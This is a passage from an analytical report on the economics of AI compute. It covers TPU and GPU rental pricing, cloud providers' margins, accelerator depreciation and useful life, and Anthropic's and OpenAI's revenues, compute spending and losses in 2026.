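Anthropic's leases with Broadcom are a better check on the formula because they cover only equipment. They total $161.2 billion over five years, an average of $32.2 billion a year. That is $9.2 billion per gigawatt-year if the leases cover the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's filing, or $7.2 billion if they also include the gigawatt from the earlier deal. The example's $8.8 billion falls between the two.

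CoreWeave's forecasts are a check on the total rent. The company expects to end 2026 with more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power and revenue running at $20–21 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about $11 billion per gigawatt-year, averaged across old and new chips and contracts.

### Why a TPU costs Google less

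In November 2025, Patel and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate of TPU costs. They compared the total cost of ownership of Google's Ironwood chip with that of Nvidia's GB200, including each chip's share of the surrounding servers and network. They estimated that Ironwood cost Google about 44% less. Anthropic, renting from Google, could pay up to about 30% less than the cost of a GB200 and 41% less than that of a GB300.

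Most of the saving comes from lower supplier margins. Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75%, and it earns this on processors, switches, memory and cables as well as the GPU. Google also pays Broadcom a high margin, but mainly on the chip. The TPU network is also cheaper because the chips connect directly to their neighbours and need fewer switches.

The estimates give a rough idea of Google's profit. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's rent at $1.60 per TPU-hour. If that is 30% below the cost of a GB200, the GB200 costs about $2.29 an hour and the TPU costs Google about $1.28. Google would keep 32 cents, or 20% of the rent, after paying for the capital. The rent comes to $14,000 per chip per year. The same analysts' $42 billion estimate implies $70,000 per chip, which fits a five-year contract.

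How much a customer saves with a cheaper chip depends on how much of its peak speed they can use. During training, an Nvidia GPU typically achieves around 30% of its advertised peak. Patel and colleagues calculate that if the GB300 runs at that level, the TPU would match its cost per useful operation by reaching 15% of its own peak for Google, or 19% for Anthropic. They think Anthropic can reach 40%, partly because Google advertises more realistic peak speeds. At 40%, Anthropic's useful operations would be about 52% cheaper than on the GB300. Without that optimistic assumption, if the TPU also ran at 30%, they would still be 37% cheaper. A customer without Anthropic's compiler specialists might lose much of this advantage.

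The saving per chip doesn't carry over directly to a gigawatt, since a TPU uses less power than a GB200. Suppose the million TPUs in Anthropic's first large order need 1.3 gigawatts, so that one gigawatt powers about 770,000. That is 60% more than Epoch AI's figure of 480,000 GB200s per gigawatt, and each TPU has nearly the same peak speed as a GB200. A gigawatt of TPUs would therefore cost Google only about 10% less to own than a gigawatt of GB200s, but when power is scarce, the extra chips may matter more to a customer than the price per hour. At $1.60 per TPU per hour, a gigawatt of TPUs would bring in $10.8 billion a year, close to what CoreWeave earns.

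These figures come from an outside model of a private contract and predate the eighth-generation TPUs. The newer figures are Google's own. Kurian told investors in September 2026 that the company offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference. IEEE ComSoc's account of his remarks gives no baseline for either number, so they can't replace the 2025 comparison with Nvidia.

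### Renting compared with selling

Google can also sell the gigawatt. On Nowak's assumptions, it spends $18.4 billion on the equipment and collects $26.25 billion on delivery, for a gross profit of about $7.9 billion. The table compares this with a five-year rental, using the running costs from the example and assuming the equipment is worth nothing afterwards.

| Per gigawatt | Sale | Rental at $8bn a year | Rental at $11bn a year |
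|---|---|---|---|
| Google's spending on equipment | $18.4bn | $18.4bn | $18.4bn |
| Cash received, after running costs | $26.25bn on delivery | $4.9bn a year | $7.9bn a year |
| Time to recover the spending | On delivery | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Total profit over five years | $7.9bn | $6.1bn | $21.1bn |
| Profit in today's money, after an 8% return on capital | $7.9bn | $1.1bn | $13.1bn |

Renting and selling are equally profitable in today's money at a rent of about $9.7 billion. If Google can charge $11 billion, renting earns considerably more, but all of the extra profit comes from the fifth year. If the customer left after four years and Google found no replacement, renting would earn about the same as selling, despite the added risk. A good residual value would make renting more profitable again.

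Whether Google should rent or sell its TPUs also depends on what it's short of. If chips are scarce, it should compare the profit per TPU, which is probably higher for renting. If power or money is scarce, a sale looks better, since it uses none of Google's electricity and frees the $18.4 billion for the next batch. According to Nishball and colleagues, the industry's main constraint moved from data centres in 2025 to chips in early 2026, and financing had become one of the largest obstacles by mid-2026. Google may therefore have good reasons to do both, and to change the mix from year to year.

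Selling also brings revenue forward. If sold, Nowak's 3.2 gigawatts would produce $84 billion of revenue and about $25 billion of gross profit in 2027. Renting out the same capacity at $11 billion per gigawatt would bring in at most $35 billion that year, and only if every machine was running by January. The rental income would continue without new sales, but Google would have to keep selling to maintain the $84 billion.

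Google may earn money in a third way when Broadcom supplies a system to Anthropic. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, suggest that Google might have received one-off royalties on such systems, though Google hasn't confirmed this. It would collect less per gigawatt from a royalty than from a direct sale, but it would spend almost nothing because Broadcom or its lenders pay for the equipment.

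### What CoreWeave and Oracle earn from renting

CoreWeave is the clearest real example, because renting out accelerators is nearly its whole business. The figures below come from its results for the third quarter of 2026 and from two earlier releases, *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (CoreWeave, 2026) and its third-quarter release (CoreWeave, 2025).

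| Quarter | Revenue | Operating income | Operating margin | Net interest | Interest as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $584m | $117m | 20% | $104m | 18% |
| July–September 2025 | $1,365m | $52m | 4% | $311m | 23% |
| April–June 2026 | $2,575m | −$49m | −2% | $640m | 25% |
| July–September 2026 | $3,661m | $207m | 6% | $846m | 23% |

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the latest quarter, and its operating income covered only about a fourth of its interest. It would have needed an operating margin of around 23% to break even before tax. The interest works out to about 7.2% a year on the $46.9 billion of debt the company had at the end of September.

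These margins are low even for a rental business. In the $35 billion example, a rent of $11.9 billion leaves $1.8 billion after running costs and five-year depreciation, an operating margin of 15%. At that margin, the supplier just earns its 8% cost of capital. So a positive operating margin doesn't by itself show that renting covers the cost of capital, and a 6% margin falls well short.

CoreWeave's explanation is growth. It expects to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and facilities in 2026, almost three times its revenue, and it has contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of power, of which only about 1.7 are active. It therefore has large debts and start-up costs for capacity that isn't earning revenue yet. Intrator said the adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay, had reached double digits a quarter ahead of plan.

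The example suggests that growth accounts for much of the interest. With 75% debt at 7.25%, interest on a fully rented gigawatt would take 16% of revenue in the first year and an average of 10% over five years, compared with 23% at CoreWeave. If growth were the only problem, interest's share of revenue should fall as new sites open, but it has stayed between 23% and 25% in the last three quarters shown. An analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". That may be too harsh for a company that added $1 billion of quarterly revenue in three months, but CoreWeave forecasts that its interest will rise to $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth quarter.

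Oracle's rental margin is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Google's TPU rental to Anthropic would earn a higher operating margin than any large GPU rental they had seen, and that only Oracle's contract with OpenAI came close. By May 2026, however, Ontiveros and colleagues reported that cloud profits at both Oracle and CoreWeave had been lower than investors expected. Both findings could be true if the OpenAI contract is profitable over its life but expensive to start, which would be normal for a company that pays for leased buildings before they fill up.

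Oracle's contract with OpenAI is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc. That averages $60 billion a year, so each percentage point of operating margin is worth $600 million a year to Oracle, and a few points could decide whether the contract earns enough to cover its interest.

Chip designers earn far more on each dollar of sales than clouds do. When a cloud buys $100 of Nvidia equipment, Nvidia keeps about $75 after production costs and collects it around the time of delivery. The cloud has to recover its $100 from customers over several years, with interest. It also sells much the same thing as every other cloud with Nvidia GPUs, so it can charge a premium only for speed, reliability or capacity that is available now. Google avoids some of this pressure on its margins because it designs the TPU itself and other clouds have few TPUs to offer.

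A cloud that buys its chips can still improve its margin by hosting models instead of renting out bare capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to Claude and other models, earned an operating margin of about 55% in early 2026. Anthropic's sales there were running at about $26 billion a year per gigawatt of capacity, more than twice CoreWeave's rental revenue per gigawatt. But Amazon's share of those sales depends on how much customers use the models, and Amazon has no five-year take-or-pay contract to protect it if they stop.

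## How long does an accelerator keep earning?

The returns above mostly assume that customers pay for the machines for five years. In the $35 billion example, the supplier must recover $8.8 billion a year over five years, $13.6 billion a year over three, or $6.7 billion a year over seven. Seven years of payments instead of five would lower the annual break-even rent from $11.9 billion to $9.8 billion.

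At $11 billion, roughly what CoreWeave earns per gigawatt, the supplier would need about 5.7 years of full rent to recover its investment and earn the 8% return. If its customers left after four years and nobody replaced them, it would be almost $9 billion short in today's money.

### Breaking down and falling behind

Few accelerators break down within that time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the claim that busy GPUs last one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Another common figure, a 9% yearly failure rate, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. But most memory faults clear after a restart, so the 9% figure isn't the rate at which chips need replacing.

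Zeoli finds better data from Delta, an American academic computing cluster whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82% of their H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements. Still, both rates are far too low for breakdowns to determine how long a chip keeps earning.

Economic ageing matters much more than physical wear. A newer chip does the same work with less electricity and for less money, which limits what customers will pay for an older one. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times as much work as the old one. A customer who can use either will pay at most $2 an hour for the old chip. If the next generation is three times faster again at the same rent, that limit falls to 67 cents. The owner should switch the old chip off once its rent no longer covers its running cost, even if it still works perfectly.

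The A100 has been through most of this process. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and six years later it rents for $1.02–1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts its running cost at about 40 cents an hour, so it still rents for roughly three times what it costs to run.

When power is scarce, an old chip uses electricity that could run a new one. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, Zeoli's figures imply that three A100s use about as much electricity as one GB300. Together, the A100s bring in $3.06–4.74 an hour. A GB300 brings in about $4 an hour on a six-year contract or $6.75 on a one-year contract, but paying for the new equipment takes about $2 of that. At these prices, replacing the A100s makes sense only for an owner who can get something close to the one-year price.

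### The lives that owners use in their accounts

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the useful lives they assume for their servers in recent years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that three or four years used to be common and that five or six is now the norm. Alphabet uses six, and its last extension added about $3 billion to its expected 2023 earnings, according to Elder in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*.

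In early 2025, Meta raised the useful life it assumes for most servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, as Hudson Labs reports from Meta's filings. Around the same time, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years back to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. It also took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early.

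Cooper argues that both companies could be right, because accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should use a three-year life, but it should also subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation.

A company that overestimates how long its accelerators will last must record larger expenses later. Suppose it depreciates $100 million of accelerators over six years, at $16.7 million a year. After three years, $50 million of the cost is still on its books. If it then decides that the machines will last only one more year, it must charge the whole $50 million in that year, and it doesn't restate the profits from earlier years.

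### Michael Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits in this way. AMR Times reported that he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that Nvidia brings out new products every two or three years, so companies buying its chips had no good reason to assume longer lives. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In the same post, which DIY Investor quotes, he wrote that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%.

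A short product cycle doesn't necessarily mean a short useful life. Nvidia has released at least two generations since the A100, but cloud providers still rent it out. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

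But a busy chip can still be a bad investment. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the spending may not have earned enough. An H100 that rents for 50 cents an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run is worth keeping on, but it earns only $876 a year towards a purchase price of perhaps $40,000. Rental prices are therefore a better test of Burry's accusation than utilisation.

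### What the rental prices show

SemiAnalysis publishes two price indices for the H100. The first, described in *The Great GPU Shortage*, tracks the price of a one-year contract. Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, and checks their answers against actual deals. The second is a composite updated hourly. According to *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it blends the survey results with a weighted average of prices from clouds and online marketplaces, in which hyperscalers count for more. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals and advises lenders to neoclouds, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

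| H100 rent per hour | Composite index | One-year contract, middle half of survey |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |
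| Mid-November 2026 | $2.82 | – |

The composite has barely moved since late 2025, probably because clouds rarely change their posted prices, even when they have nothing left to rent out. Contract prices are more informative, since most rentals by value are on contracts. They had been falling for two years, to about $1.70, when Burry made his accusation, and then rose by almost 40% in five months.

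By Zeoli's estimate, a supplier that bought an H100 in late 2023 would have paid $40,000, including the chip's share of the server, network and storage. If it rented the chip out on three consecutive one-year contracts at $2.98, $2.00 and $1.70 an hour, it would have collected about $48,000 after running costs of 40 cents an hour. That is just enough to recover the price with an 8% return, so a three-year life would have been long enough for this buyer, and any later rent would be profit.

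A supplier that bought a year later at the same price would have collected only about $25,000 in its first two years. Whether it does well depends on how long the high rents of 2026 last.

### How much of this is the shortage?

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Supply was also limited because some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters after memory prices soared and server makers raised their own prices even more. AI labs also kept their old H100s. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. It reports that some renewed for four years, but the end date it gives, 2028, suggests a shorter extension. These reports are anecdotal, though the firm has many contacts in the market.

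The one-year price fell by about 24% a year between late 2023 and October 2025. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about $1.50 in March 2026. It was $2.35, so by this rough estimate the shortage accounts for more than a third of the March price. The true share could be smaller, because GPUs were also scarce in 2023, which raised the starting price, and the 24% rate may therefore overstate the effect of normal ageing.

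Old chips have also kept falling behind new ones in price during the shortage. The investor Tunguz, citing an index from the company Ornn, reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in early 2026. The older H200 also became more expensive, but the B200's premium over it widened from 28 cents to $1.80.

The table below recalculates the $35 billion example for a supplier that has to find new customers every year, first with a constant market rent and then with rent falling by 24% a year.

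| Years of rental | Rent needed each year if it stays level | First-year rent needed if it falls 24% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $16.7bn | $21.1bn |
| 5 | $11.9bn | $18.3bn |
| 7 | $9.8bn | $17.9bn |

Years six and seven are very valuable if rents stay level, but if rents fall at the earlier rate, they reduce the required first-year rent by only about 2%. At that rate of decline, the rent no longer covers the running costs by the eighth year. Owners whose chips last seven years, as they expected, can therefore still lose money if they count on the last two years to pay for the equipment.

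### Was Burry right?

On this evidence, three years is too short an estimate of these chips' useful life. Even when the market bottomed in October 2025, an H100 rented for about four times its running cost, and the A100 is still being rented after more than six years. The evidence for a six-year life is weaker, because no H100 is that old yet and the A100's current rents are partly due to the shortage.

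Zeoli's criticism of the accounts is probably better. An H100 bought in 2023 and rented at short-term prices would earn half of its six-year cash in the first two years, but owners charge the same depreciation every year. This makes young chips look more profitable than they are, and old chips less. The two errors would cancel out in a fleet of mixed ages, but owners have been buying so fast that most of their chips are young. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash after running costs while the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% once it stops growing. Reported margins would then fall by nine points even if no chips failed.

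This criticism applies less to anchor contracts. If a lab pays a fixed rent for five years, equal yearly depreciation matches the income well. But a supplier that depreciates the machines over six years still has a sixth of their cost on its books when the contract ends, and must then find someone to rent or buy them.

### What the machines are worth after the first contract

The residual value depends on the rent the next customer will pay. Suppose the supplier in the $35 billion example loses its customer after five years. If it re-rents the machines for $6 billion in the sixth year, and rents then fall by 24% a year, the remaining cash is worth about $4.2 billion, or 12% of the original price. If a shortage keeps the sixth-year rent at $11.9 billion, the machines are worth about $18.4 billion, or 53%. Even a modest change matters to owners who have borrowed heavily, as in the earlier loan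 example.

Lenders have little evidence for estimating how long an accelerator will keep earning. Rajgopal notes that few used AI chips are sold and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Nishball and colleagues add that contracts on future GPU rents, which would show what investors expect, have no active market. Most lenders avoid the problem by requiring repayment before the customer's contract ends. In some newer deals, Nvidia guarantees a minimum rent.

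### Short-lived chips in long-lived buildings

The supplier must also consider the building, which it may have leased for 15 years or more. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* disclosure (2026) lists $182.9 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of March, mostly for data centres, with terms of up to 30 years. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of such leases at the end of June, according to techstock01's *Microsoft*.

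Customers commit for much less time. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its contracted commercial revenue had an average duration of 2.3 years. That figure includes office software and other products, so it doesn't directly measure GPU contracts, but Microsoft clearly expects to find new customers for its buildings several times. It can also use spare space for its own products, which CoreWeave can do only on a much smaller scale.

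A long building lease can make it worth running old chips for longer. If the supplier in the $35 billion example can't sublet the building, switching off the machines saves only the $1.3 billion a year spent on power and upkeep. If income from renting out the machines starts at $18.3 billion a year and falls by 24% annually, the supplier would keep them running until the tenth year, even though they would stop covering their full running costs, including the lease, after the seventh. Some old chips may therefore still be in use because their owners have to pay for the building anyway.

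Filling the building with new chips can also be difficult, because they may need more power and different cooling. But if power connections stay scarce, an old lease on a site with a good one could be worth more than the tenant pays.

Microsoft raised its estimate of its buildings' useful life from 15 to 25 years in July 2026. This barely changes its profit but lowers its reported capital spending. American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the building's life, commonly 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will stay out of capital spending. For this reason, the company lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its investment plans.

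## What does a frontier developer earn on the compute it buys?

Suppliers hope to collect rent from the labs for five years or more, and the labs have to pay it from their sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $17.0 billion, or $1.72 for every dollar of compute. It still made a small operating loss, because staff, sales costs and other expenses came to slightly more than the remaining 72 cents. OpenAI's loss in the same quarter was larger than its revenue.

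How bad these results are depends on how one counts the cost of research. Most of Anthropic's compute goes into models it can't sell yet, so its accounts combine the income from one generation of models with the cost of developing the next.

### What a lab's accounts contain

Labs sell both metered use and subscriptions. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for metered use of Opus 5.5, its model for complex coding and professional work. Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly fee, starting at $20 for individuals, for a limited amount of use. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts metered revenue at $26.3 billion and subscription revenue at $6.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

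Metered revenue grows when customers assign longer tasks, because an agent may call the model many times to fix one bug. A subscriber pays nothing extra for those calls until the allowance runs out.

Inference for customers is the main direct cost of sales. Research and development covers the compute for experiments and training, and researchers' pay. The remaining expenses include sales staff, administration and the share that cloud providers keep when they resell the lab's models.

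| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $100 |
| Direct cost of sales | $2.4bn | $15 |
| Research and development | $9.7bn | $60 |
| Everything else | $4.9bn | $30 |
| Operating loss | $0.7bn | $4 |

The two largest named costs come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research, but it probably also includes researchers' pay and other research expenses, because Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion. "Everything else" is total expenses minus these two costs.

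Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and less than a third to serving customers. The split is an estimate that requires some judgment, because a lab can use the same accelerators for both. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If Anthropic had assigned another tenth of the bill to serving customers instead of research, its gross margin would have been about five points lower, but its operating loss would have been the same.

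### How profitable is serving customers?

Direct costs were $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, a gross margin of about 85%, matching the figure in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin was about 12% a year earlier. Revenue had since grown fourteenfold, while direct costs had little more than doubled.

Outside estimates are lower. In May 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on inference in the mid-60s, up from 38% in 2025 and −94% in 2024, when serving customers cost almost twice what they paid. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated about 44% for the second quarter.

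Sales through clouds probably explain part of the difference. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the cloud's share of these sales as a sales and marketing cost, so the share doesn't reduce its gross margin. In the earlier example of a $100 sale that costs $40 to serve and earns the cloud $30, Anthropic reports a gross margin of 60%. If it subtracted the cloud's share from revenue, it would report sales of $70 and a gross margin of 43%.

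The gap between 85% and the mid-60s is about $3.3 billion in the first half, which could be part of the $4.9 billion of other expenses. The cost of serving free users may also explain some of the gap. PitchBook's 44% looks too low, because Anthropic had 55% of its first-half revenue left after every cost except research.

Selling through a cloud also gives the lab capacity that it hasn't reserved. Anthropic pays more for this capacity than for capacity on a multi-year contract, but doesn't have to commit to it years ahead. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon combines a flat infrastructure fee, a share of revenue and extra terms once sales pass certain levels. OpenAI, which used to book only its share of Microsoft's sales, has recently started selling through Amazon in the same way as Anthropic, so the two labs' revenues may become easier to compare.

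### One model or the whole company

One way to judge a lab's profit is to follow a single model from development to retirement:

Profit on a model = m × R × T − D

- R is the model's revenue per year.
- T is the number of years it stays on sale.
- m is the share of revenue left after serving customers and paying the clouds.
- D is what the lab spent to develop it.

The other way is to take the whole company over one year:

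Company profit = m × R − D′ − F

D′ is the year's spending on the next model, and F is the cost of administration, sales staff and other overheads.

Suppose a lab brings out a new model every year and sells it for one year. Each model earns back twice its development cost, but each costs three times as much to develop as the one before. Ignoring overheads, and with m at 50%, the accounts look like this:

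| Year | Revenue | Left after serving customers | Spending on the next model | Company result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $4bn | $2bn | $3bn | −$1bn |
| 3 | $12bn | $6bn | $9bn | −$3bn |
| 4 | $36bn | $18bn | $27bn | −$9bn |

The model that cost $1 billion brings in $2 billion, the $3 billion model brings in $6 billion, and the $9 billion model brings in $18 billion. Each model on sale has earned twice what it cost, yet the lab has lost $14 billion in four years and its losses are growing. It loses money whenever development costs grow by a larger factor from one model to the next (here three) than the ratio of each model's revenue to its cost (here two).

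Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has used this kind of reasoning in interviews to explain why a lab can report losses while its models earn back their cost. If the lab in the example held its development spending at $9 billion in year four, it would make a $9 billion profit.

But the lab may not be able to hold its spending at that level. If its rivals keep spending more, customers may leave for a better model before the year is over, and the lab won't earn the revenue in the table. In that case, development spending is a cost of keeping customers, and the company's losses are a fair measure of the business.

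The profit in this example is also easily lost. If a rival took all of the $9 billion model's customers after six months, the lab would only break even. A 25% price cut for the whole year would have the same effect, because revenue would fall to $27 billion while serving customers still cost $18 billion.

### Have any models paid for themselves?

Epoch AI made an early estimate of this for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimated that OpenAI made a gross profit on running the model, but that this profit was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the months before the launch. A successor replaced GPT-5 as OpenAI's leading model after only about four months. The estimate depends on which research one counts as GPT-5's, since some of that work also helped later models.

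Anthropic's filing allows a rough test for 2026, though only for all its models together. In the first half of the year, it had about $9.0 billion left after every cost except research. Much of the work behind the models it was selling was probably done in 2025. Its revenue and reported ratio of revenue to compute imply that it spent about $7.3 billion on compute that year. If the 38% inference margin for 2025 is right, about $2.8 billion of that went to serving customers, leaving $4.5 billion for research.

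Six months of sales therefore covered the previous year's research compute about twice. Counting researchers' pay and the work that some of the models on sale needed in 2026 would lower that ratio, but Anthropic still seems to have passed the single-model test by a wide margin. It spent $9.7 billion on research in the same six months, $0.7 billion more than it had left from sales, so it reported an operating loss even though its existing models were very profitable.

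### Why Anthropic slipped back into a loss

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0bn | $3.0bn | 145% | Loss |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | $0.97bn |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.57bn |

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) provides the revenue history, and most of the compute figures follow from ratios in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the second quarter of 2026 was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the last seven.

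Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and its compute spending grew by 78%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributes its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

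The operating loss would have disappeared if the short-term compute had been 12% cheaper. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis put the rent for a GB300 about 40% lower on a six-year contract than on a one-year contract. Anthropic can therefore probably improve its margin by signing longer contracts, but it then has to pay for the capacity even if demand is lower than expected.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19%. That is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, forecast a profit that Anthropic comfortably reached on the adjusted measure but missed by more than $1.5 billion on the standard one.

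The net loss of $23.3 billion is a much weaker measure of how the business is doing. About $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so when Anthropic becomes more valuable, it owes them something worth more and records the increase as a loss, but it doesn't pay this out in cash. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, partly because stock-based pay and the donation charges are also non-cash expenses.

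### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI hasn't published a filing like Anthropic's. Its latest figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarised in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
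| Adjusted operating result | $2.5bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Stock-based pay | About $1.1bn | $2.6bn |
| Donation charges | $2.0bn | – |
| Result after these items | −$0.6bn | −$13.5bn |

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, but its costs rose by about $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Excluding stock-based pay, it lost $21.0 billion across the second and third quarters. Its operating loss for all of 2025 was about the same, which Cape Fear Advisors put at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft.

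The labs differ partly because of their customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, while OpenAI spends relatively heavily on inference for free users, as Ontiveros and colleagues point out. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Outsiders don't know how much of OpenAI's compute goes to research, so they can't apply the single-model test to its 2026 models with much confidence.

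The revenue figures also aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's include the cloud providers' share. If all $4.9 billion of Anthropic's other expenses in the first half had gone to cloud providers, subtracting them would have cut its revenue by 30%. The same percentage cut in the third quarter would leave $11.9 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10.0 billion.

Annualised revenue, which projects a recent short period over a full year, deserves more caution. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, says that OpenAI reported an annualised figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

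### What shortens a model's earning life

A rival's release can take customers quickly, since many companies already use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever performs better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period of weaker models, when users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By November Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, so each of those versions had little time to earn revenue as the latest Opus.

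OpenAI's growth recovered in the same quarter, as demand for its newer models and business products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The timing fits Mowshowitz's explanation, but the effect on relative sales was small. OpenAI's revenue rose from 58% of Anthropic's in the second quarter to 59% in the third, so Anthropic's relative lead stopped growing but barely shrank. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

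Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a lab can charge for older or simpler models. Any cloud can host an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and American companies already host it for business customers. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi version instead of relying entirely on Claude. These examples show that customers have an alternative, but not how much revenue Anthropic or OpenAI has lost to it.

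Falling prices are the easiest of these pressures to measure. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. That is 5% of second-quarter revenue, but nearly all of it comes out of profit because a price cut doesn't reduce the cost of producing a token. The $600 million is slightly more than the third-quarter operating loss. Customers would presumably have bought fewer tokens at the old prices, so the cuts may have cost Anthropic less than this.

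OpenAI has been cutting prices too. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. A high token count doesn't necessarily mean high revenue, because customers can buy many more tokens from a cheap model for the same money.

### What keeps customers paying

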